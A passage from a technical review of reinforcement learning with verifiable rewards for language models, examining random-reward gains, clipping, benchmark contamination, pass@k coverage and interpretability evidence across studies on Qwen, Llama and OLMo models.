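Ring-Zero is less clear-cut because the judge that Tang and colleagues used for the harder problems, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, saw the model's response as well as the reference answer. The reasoning in the response could therefore have influenced the judge's verdict. Replacing a rule with a judge usually changes the kind of grading error. In one MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, while an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

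There is no sign that Ring-Zero's judge rewarded empty displays of checking on a large scale. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 88.1% after self-distillation to 92.5% after the second stage of reinforcement learning, which would be hard to achieve with responses that only looked well checked. But any self-verification that the model picked up after the switch is weaker evidence of what outcome reward alone can produce.

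### Gains that survive the correction

A biased objective can explain why responses get longer, but not why more of them are right. With Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five benchmarks from 38.2%, its best score under any prompt they tried, to 51.4%. The choice of loss rule also has a small effect on accuracy compared with the gains in zero RL. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on one of their datasets and report a final average of 43.6% with the token-level rule, 44.8% with the per-response average, and 47.0% with their own rule, which averages right and wrong answers separately.

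Response length and accuracy can rise together for different reasons. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B extra pretraining on mathematics, then trained it with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses grew longer as accuracy rose, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO also improved accuracy, but responses grew much less.

The algorithm does not fully explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer either. On 500 MATH questions, its right answers averaged 4,965 characters, against 621 for its base model, and its wrong answers averaged 8,206, against 1,039. Both were about eight times as long. Dividing by length should have favoured shorter right answers, so something else must have lengthened them. R1-Zero may have written longer right answers partly because it solved harder questions, which need more working.

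Reflection was not clearly associated with higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that did not. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate, roughly as expected if reflection made no difference. However, this comparison has the same selection problem as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's.

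Length, behaviour and accuracy therefore need separate tests. Researchers can report length separately for right and wrong answers, count re-checks per thousand tokens, and compare accuracy under the same token limit. Even then, all three could rise because the loss rule lengthens responses, the scorer gives higher scores to responses containing the word "verify", and the model has simply got better at algebra.

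## Why can random rewards improve a model, and what does that show?

Dr. GRPO changed the loss rule but still scored responses against the answer key. Another useful control keeps the questions, algorithm and number of steps the same but scores each response 1 or 0 by coin toss, which makes it the RLVR equivalent of a placebo group in a drug trial.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a reward set by coin toss carries no information about which answers are right. If two runs share a starting model and every random draw but have different answer keys, both sample the same responses, make the same updates and end with the same weights, because the keys never affect a reward. So if the model improves, the reward can't have taught it the answers, though the model can still learn from the questions and its own responses.

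When a coin toss decides the rewards, every habit is on average equally common among the rewarded and penalised responses in a group, so GRPO's comparison favours none of them. This holds even for a model that is usually right, because most of its penalised responses will usually be right too.

Gupta and Joshi express this with a number called J, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, minus the share of right answers that it rejects. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In theory, a model trained with a J of 0 drifts without learning. One experiment they review fits this well. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When they were reversed on 50%, the model did not learn.

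### Large gains on one family of models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What scored 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
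| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information about what makes a response good. The researchers needed the answer key to find the questions for the wrong-answer reward, and they suggest that many of those wrong answers were close to right. The box reward teaches the model how to format its answer.

Random rewards eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, whether each response had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of being rewarded. Accuracy did not improve when the chance was zero. At 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a rewarded one, but GRPO gives these rare rewards a large weight.

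Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's release, the rewards that did not use the true answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards did clearly better. Each exam has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

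### Code that never ran

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500, although it had no interpreter. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the output 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit, and answered 3√13. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model had seen many solutions of this kind in pretraining.

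Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose gradually to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by 10 points, to about 59.5%. The shift to code could therefore explain roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. Other changes may explain the rest, such as a drop in repetitive responses, which Shao and colleagues also found helpful for this model.

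To test whether code causes the gains, the researchers changed how often it appears. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 19.4 points for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and by 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Rewarding the required box no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when only responses without Python could earn the reward. The wrong-answer reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation.

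Making an existing habit more common therefore helps only if the habit is useful to the model. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, wrote code in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its responses without code.

### How much of the gain was a low starting score?

The starting score of 49.4% comes from Qwen's default prompt. The untrained model scored 63.2% with the prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo and 68.8% with a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. The latter is only two points below the 70.8% it reached after training with coin-toss rewards. Shao and colleagues note that irrelevant text doesn't always help, so the choice of filler was partly lucky.

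Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to this kind of comparison in an online critique of several reinforcement learning papers. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that much of the apparent gain only brings the model back to its score without Qwen's chat template, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' comparison of templates.

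Much of the improvement from random rewards may therefore come from behaviour that a different prompt could also have brought out. This does not explain how random rewards bring out that behaviour, or show whether it is reasoning or recall.

### Can clipping turn noise into a push?

Shao and colleagues' explanation relies on clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO usually makes several updates using the same batch of responses. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction (here 20%) from its value when the model wrote the response, clipping removes the incentive to move it further.

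This limit affects common and rare tokens differently. Suppose a lucky toss would triple a token's odds and an unlucky one would divide them by three. These changes are much larger than in real training, but they make the effect easy to see.

| | Common token | Rare token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Range before clipping applies | 0.68 to 1.02 | 0.016 to 0.024 |
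| After a lucky toss | 0.944 | 0.058, cut to 0.024 |
| After an unlucky toss | 0.654, cut to 0.68 | 0.007, cut to 0.016 |
| Average change in log-odds | +0.06 | −0.02 |

Without clipping, both averages would be zero. The common token's probability cannot reach the upper limit of 1.02, so clipping can only make its falls smaller. For the rare token, clipping reduces both the rise and the fall, but the rise slightly more. Over many updates, a model could drift towards what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

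Shao and colleagues tested this by disabling clipping in three ways. The average gain over several random seeds disappeared. But two of the methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third removed clipping from the loss, and some of its runs still reached high accuracy. The researchers left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, but present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

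Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the claim that clipping explains the gains. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved in runs without clipping and sometimes got worse in runs with it.

They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems, because under random rewards the ordinary signal is noise that tends to cancel out. Noise accumulates with the square root of the number of steps, so at a ratio of 17, a correction that always pushed the same way would catch up after about 290 (17²) steps, within the 300 that Shao and colleagues trained for. The runs that improved without clipping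 are better evidence.

Greater confidence isn't necessary for random rewards to improve a model either. Chen and colleagues measured confidence with entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few continuations. Entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases.

Updates that cancel out can still change a model's average behaviour. Suppose a habit has a probability of 10%, and an update raises or lowers its log-odds by 1 with equal chance. The probability becomes either 23.2% or 3.9%, for an average of 13.6%. For a habit at 90%, the same updates lower the average to 86.4%. Mao and colleagues derive a general version of this effect and show that its direction depends on the model and the questions.

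Noise can explain why some unclipped runs improve, but not why code reasoning, already the more common style, rose so consistently in the clipped runs. The two sets of results are compatible if a model can improve without clipping but does so more reliably with it in some setups. However, some of Chen and colleagues' clipped runs got worse, which counts against even this explanation.

### Did the model already know the answers?

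Another explanation, contamination, concerns what training brings out rather than how it does so. If a model has already seen the test questions and their solutions, any training that makes it recite them will raise its score.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested whether models had memorized MATH-500 by showing them only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It filled in the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

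Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions exactly on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems. It completed 20% of the questions from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025. Shao and colleagues found that most of the gain from spurious rewards disappeared on AIME 2025.

The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, with five or ten calculation steps and random numbers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. True rewards steadily improved the model's performance, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the base model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500.

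That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They require long chains of arithmetic with many decimal places, where a model that invents the output of its code is likely to fail. The true reward was also different, because exact answers were so rare that the researchers gave partial credit for close ones. If the right answer is 100, a response of 100.5 scores about 0.75. So the experiment compares random rewards with a signal that is more informative than a normal outcome reward.

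Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the network. They asked why Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not scored higher from the start if it had memorised the answers, and proposed that spurious rewards activate dormant recall. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. As training with wrong-answer rewards went on, perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, it rose on both.

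Yan and colleagues also copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked whether accuracy improved. In Qwen, copying worked well up to layers 18 to 20 but much less well from layer 21. They infer that the middle layers trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. In Llama, copying recovered little accuracy at any layer. They could also strengthen or weaken the gains on contaminated tests by scaling particular neurons in the Qwen circuit up or down.

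This is good evidence that training changed a specific part of the network, but weaker evidence that the change was always recall. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by switching to code, or by putting its answer in the required box, would also count as leaked. On LiveMathBench, they found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were true, wrong or random. They suggest that better formatting or latent ability may explain the gain, since the model had no stored answers to retrieve.

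### Do stronger models have less to lose?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. In a group of 16 responses with n right, true rewards give the right ones a total advantage (reward minus the group average) of n(16 − n)/16, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This total is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. With random rewards it averages zero, so replacing true rewards with random ones loses less useful signal for the stronger model. Chen and colleagues call this loss "damage".

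The formula is symmetric, so a weak model with 2 right answers out of 16 loses only 1.75, the same as a strong model with 14. The paper separates these cases by splitting the damage into two kinds of mistake, rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones. When most responses are right, failing to reward right answers causes more of the damage. But this only explains why random rewards might harm a strong model less, not why they would improve it.

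Their experiments are more persuasive. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, improved its accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. Training then became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress when the training questions were harder.

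The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen's mathematics models. Chen and colleagues also conclude that contamination can't account for it, but they acknowledge that the distilled model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model's failure to improve suggests that leaked questions are not enough to produce a gain. Showing that they are unnecessary would require a gain on problems that were in none of the models' training data.

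### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems from templates and used them to compare two checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, which the researchers scored by coin toss. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs for each combination. Within a set, both checkpoints saw the same answers with the same rewards.

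| Who wrote the answers | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy of 16 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

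Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many right and wrong answers get rewarded by chance. Those numbers were the same for both learners here, yet the mid-training checkpoint gained more on average, so the learner's state must also matter.

A single lucky run accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point mean gain in the row where the best run reached 80.0%. That run gained 66.5 points, which adds about 4.2 points to the mean of 16 runs. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each on average. The last row is more convincing because its mean gain would still be about 12 points without its best run.

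Picking the best run also reintroduces the answer key, because someone has to grade the runs to find the best one. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among 16 runs can add up to 4 bits of information about the right answers (log₂ 16 = 4). Even this little information can determine whether the reported score is 14% or 80%. The best run shows that a model can reach a high score without correct rewards, but the result to expect from training is the mean across runs.

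### Questions made of random tokens

The text of the question is another possible source of information. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from later in mid-training, with 20.5% accuracy, and replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one version they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and end with a number, while in the other they made the whole prompt random. They ran each version 32 times with coin-toss rewards and tested the model on real word problems.

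The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5%, while no run without it scored above 23% at any point. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither version gave the model a problem to solve, so it can't have learned from solving the training questions. The instruction apparently made it write something like a worked solution, and some of the random updates then made that behaviour more effective on real problems.

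The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, so it gives little indication of how often this happens. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the change may be superficial. For example, the model may have become better at turning what it already knows into text. Their arithmetic tests limited responses to 96 tokens, so simply reaching the answer sooner could have raised the score.

### Random reward as a probe

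Mao and colleagues use these gains to measure what a model is ready to learn. They took OLMo 2 checkpoints from different points in its training and trained them further with true rewards and, separately, with random rewards. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, true rewards added only 0.4 points on average and random rewards 0.5. At the end of pretraining, true rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points.

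Four of the eight runs behind that last mean finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged somewhere between 8% and 17%, close to the starting score of 13.5%. The effect also varied across 12 mid-training checkpoints. The mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

OLMo 2's mid-training data included grade-school word problems like those in the test. Random rewards may have begun to work because the model had just been trained on the skill but did not yet use it reliably. Latent ability explains this improvement better than leaked answers do, since the test problems were new. However, the data mixture and the learning rate also changed at that stage.

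Models with the same score before training can differ in this kind of readiness. Two OLMo checkpoints started at 3.5%, but their best runs with true rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

### What true rewards add

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, true rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The difference is about a quarter of the gain from true rewards, but it measures the answer key's contribution only if true rewards also produce the full placebo effect. Both runs started from a score that a better prompt could raise to 68.8%. Measured from there, true rewards added 9.7 points and random rewards added 2.0.

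The two rewards also changed the model differently. With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code, then gradually less as its prose solutions improved. With random rewards, the share of code kept rising. True rewards also moved Qwen2.5-7B away from code, which it used badly. Across the rewards that changed that model's approach, switching from code to prose accounted for 93.9% of the gain. Random rewards can strengthen a habit, but they do so regardless of whether it works.

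The difference between true and random rewards is clearest in OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, where true rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. Someone who had tested only Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 could easily have concluded that it hardly matters whether the rewards are correct.

ToRL's models came from the same Qwen2.5-Math family as the models that Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards, so some of ToRL's increase in code use might have happened without correct rewards. Shao and colleagues counted responses that contained Python but didn't count repaired mistakes, so their experiments don't show whether random rewards would also make a model correct itself more often.

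## Can the trained model do anything the base model could not?

Random rewards can raise a model's score even though they contain no information about which answers are right. Rewards based on correctness do contain that information, so training on them could in principle enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. To test this, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it eventually solves everything the trained model solves.

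### How many attempts count as "can"?

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, there are 120 possible sets of three, and 56 of those contain no correct answer. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives only 48.8%. That shortcut comes out too low on average, whereas the formula is unbiased, which means that it averages to the true value over repeated experiments.

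A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts has a pass@k on that problem of 1.6% at k = 16, 12% at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024. Whether the base model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

The ranking of two models can also reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. At k = 1, the trained model scores 45% and the base model scores 10%. At k = 256, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model cannot score above 50%.

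### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by zero RL, mostly the SimpleRL-Zoo models, using the same prompts for both. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

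*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead over their starting models, and takes this as a sign of stronger or new reasoning. But the comparison stopped at k = 16, and most of the crossings that Yue and colleagues saw came at larger k, so the sampling budget may have been too small to show one.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tracked both measures over time:

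| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They conclude that training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. The table also suggests that much of the narrowing came from training too long on too few problems. On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4, while pass@1 on the training problems kept rising quickly.

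The narrowing also had exceptions. When the researchers compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

The trained models' answers are less varied, which explains part of the loss. When a trained model's temperature was raised until its output was about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little, but the base model still did better at large k.

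On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Among the coding problems that Yue and colleagues list, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved. That might be a new ability, or the starting model might solve the problem too rarely for a success to appear in a finite sample.

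To test whether the trained model's reasoning was new to the base model, the researchers measured its perplexity under the base model, which is lower when the base model gives the text a higher probability. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had low perplexity, about the same as the base model's own more typical responses. This supports their view that training promotes text the base model would plausibly write. But perplexity averages over every token, so it can hide a single unlikely step, which could be the idea that solves the problem. If a response of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.20, replacing one ordinary token with a one-in-a-million token raises the perplexity only to about 1.22.

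### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. With k = 1,024 attempts per problem, a program that only guessed would solve about 19 of the 30 problems. Models do not guess evenly across that range, but a large k still gives bad reasoning many chances to reach a right answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains why base models catch up. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged the reasoning, and the researchers confirmed its reliability with manual checks. By this measure, the DAPO model trained from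 Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions to AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model gave at least one response with valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the figure for the trained model was 4 of 6. They also removed the problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, which left 18, and the two curves looked much as before.

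One of the base model's responses that they print as correct shows how hard such judgements are. The problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four listed items. Qwen2.5-7B gets a negative number, writes that "there is an error in our calculations", and tries again. After reaching another contradiction, it starts a third time and uses the right equation, but it adds the ownership totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. The two slips cancel out, and it gives the right answer, 73. A reader could accept the response for its method or reject it for its arithmetic. The response also shows a base model recognising its own failed attempts and trying another approach without any reinforcement learning.

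The choice of judge matters more for the base model than for the trained one. If the base model writes one valid solution in 1,024 attempts and the judge wrongly rejects it, the problem counts as unsolved. If a trained model writes 50 valid solutions, the judge can wrongly reject several and the problem still counts as solved. Wen and colleagues also require the reasoning to be complete, which counts against a model that skips steps. But if a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 20 times, a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of flawed solutions has a 64% chance of accepting at least one and crediting the model with solving the problem.

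Guessing cannot explain the coding results either, because passing a full set of unit tests by luck is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up with the trained models on coding too. Those starting models had already been fine-tuned, so this was not a test of zero RL. Wen and colleagues cite another team's coding results in which the trained model kept its lead.

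### Does answer reward favour sound reasoning?

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With a large group of responses, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

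flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 10%, α is 90% and β is 10%, half of the right answers come from flawed reasoning. Correct reasoning still gets an average advantage of +1.87, and flawed reasoning gets −0.21, so training favours correct reasoning.

The same comparison determines whether any unrewarded habit spreads, and in both cases p must start above zero. The proof therefore supports amplification but does not show that training creates reasoning the base model lacked.

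It also depends on α being larger than β, which is not always the case. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single hard geometry problem. The model sometimes wrote the right answer, 40, with no working and was rewarded for it. Over 58 steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Once a model can reliably recall the answer to a training problem, reasoning no longer earns it more reward on that problem. Training on one problem is an extreme case, but a model can also be rewarded for lucky or memorised answers to hard problems in an ordinary training set.

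### Longer training and a larger model

The loss of coverage might also be due to training that was too short or too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) team suggested that earlier experiments had often used a single domain, such as mathematics, and ended before real exploration could begin. The team found new reasoning patterns after training, but also some loss in pass@k. Longer training alone is unlikely to fix this, since coverage in Yue and colleagues' run got worse with more steps. A broader range of problems may matter more.

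Ring-Zero, the largest zero RL run, gave a mixed result. During early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as a phase of "discovery", in which the model becomes able to solve more problems, followed by one of "sharpening", in which it solves them more reliably.

The early rise counts against the idea that training can only narrow the range of problems a model solves, but it need not mean that the model gained an ability the base model lacked. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.05% to 0.2%, pass@1024 rises from 40% to 87%, even though the base model could already solve the problem about once in 2,000 attempts. The model may also have been learning to answer in the required format, since an unfamiliar prompt template can make a base model perform far below its ability.

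It is also unclear why pass@1024 levelled off. The model may have reached the limit of what it could learn, or the test may have had few unsolved problems left.

### Sampling differently from the base model

Pass@k is a generous measure because it assumes a perfect checker. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, someone still has to pick out the right answer. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) got about the same performance from a base model as RLVR provides, without needing a checker. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) describes Karan and Du's method as resampling guided by likelihood, with no training.

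The idea is to favour responses with a high overall probability, whereas lowering the temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model starts a solution with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. Step A leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each full response has a probability of 6%. Step B leads to only one, so that response has a probability of 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two first steps and rescales them, so the model chooses A 69% of the time. If we instead square and rescale the probabilities of whole responses, it chooses the response that starts with B 82% of the time. Favouring likely whole responses helps when the model spreads its probability over many different mistakes but tends to arrive at the same correct solution.

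Karan and Du's result is stronger evidence than a high pass@k that the base model already had the ability, because their method never uses the right answer. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, since a trained model doesn't have to search for a likely response each time it is used. The two methods may also produce different behaviour even when their accuracy is equal. The resampled solutions might contain fewer mistakes, while a trained model makes mistakes and corrects them.

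### New solutions without new behaviour, and the reverse

The dispute over pass@k is about which problems a model can solve, and resolving it would not necessarily settle whether self-correction or tool use emerged.

Training can change a model's behaviour a great deal without enabling it to solve new problems. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, zero RL made Llama-3.1-8B verify its work much more often. Yue and colleagues tested the SimpleRL-Zoo version of the same model and found that the base model caught up with it at large k. The trained model was right more often, but it did not solve a wider range of problems.

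Conversely, a model can become able to solve new problems just by getting better at steps it already takes. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, and training raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 95%, the chance of solving the problem rises from about one in a million to 36%. In practice the model can now solve a new problem, but it has not learned to check its work or do anything else new.

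Pass@k also depends on what the model has memorised, since leaked answers raise the scores of both the base and trained models. Researchers can rule this out by using synthetic tasks and controlling the pretraining data.

### Features that appeared during training

Counting solved problems measures only a model's output. Several groups have looked for changes inside the network by examining its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text.

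*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports the strongest evidence that training adds something new. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Individual features often respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers trained the autoencoder on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at the end of reinforcement learning, which gave 24,576 features, and then applied it to 29 checkpoints from the training run. They scored each feature by how strongly and broadly it responded to words associated with reasoning, compared with other words.

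Thirteen features scored close to zero in the first few checkpoints and clearly above zero by the end. The researchers interpreted four of them. One responds to the phrase that introduces the final answer, one to the start of a structured solution ("Identify the condition"), one to "we can write" before a new equation, and one to words such as "test" and "using". The researchers conclude that training constructed these behaviours rather than amplifying existing ones.

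The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The base model already answered 65% of MATH-500 correctly, so it must often have stated a final answer before the matching feature received a positive score. A near-zero score therefore does not prove that the behaviour was missing. The score could also rise because the model writes certain phrases more often, even if the network could always represent them. Feeding identical text to every checkpoint would distinguish this from a change in what the network can represent. The choice of dictionary also matters, because an autoencoder fitted to the final model may describe that model's activations better than those of earlier checkpoints. None of the four interpreted features concerns finding or repairing a mistake.

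### Signals of error that barely changed

Bangera and Gupta took grade-school problems that OLMo-2-1B-Instruct had solved correctly and planted an error in an early step of the working, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from the activations whether the working contained an error. They measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with an error higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

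Across 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, the score for the added-3 error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Scores for two other kinds of error were also flat. Another probe, used to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, reached 0.93 at the final answer but did little better than chance during the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

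Performance did not improve much, so there was little for an internal change to explain. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128. The earliest checkpoint had also already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the experiment would have missed any earlier change. A steady probe score shows that the activations contain about as much readable information about errors as before, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

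Zhu and colleagues studied reflection inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model that reflected in about 0.6% of cases. They collected the model's activations just before it wrote "wait", using text from a fine-tuned model to make this happen often enough. For comparison, they collected activations at the same tokens, such as full stops, where no reflection followed. When they reduced the activations to two dimensions, the two groups formed separate clusters, as they did in a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

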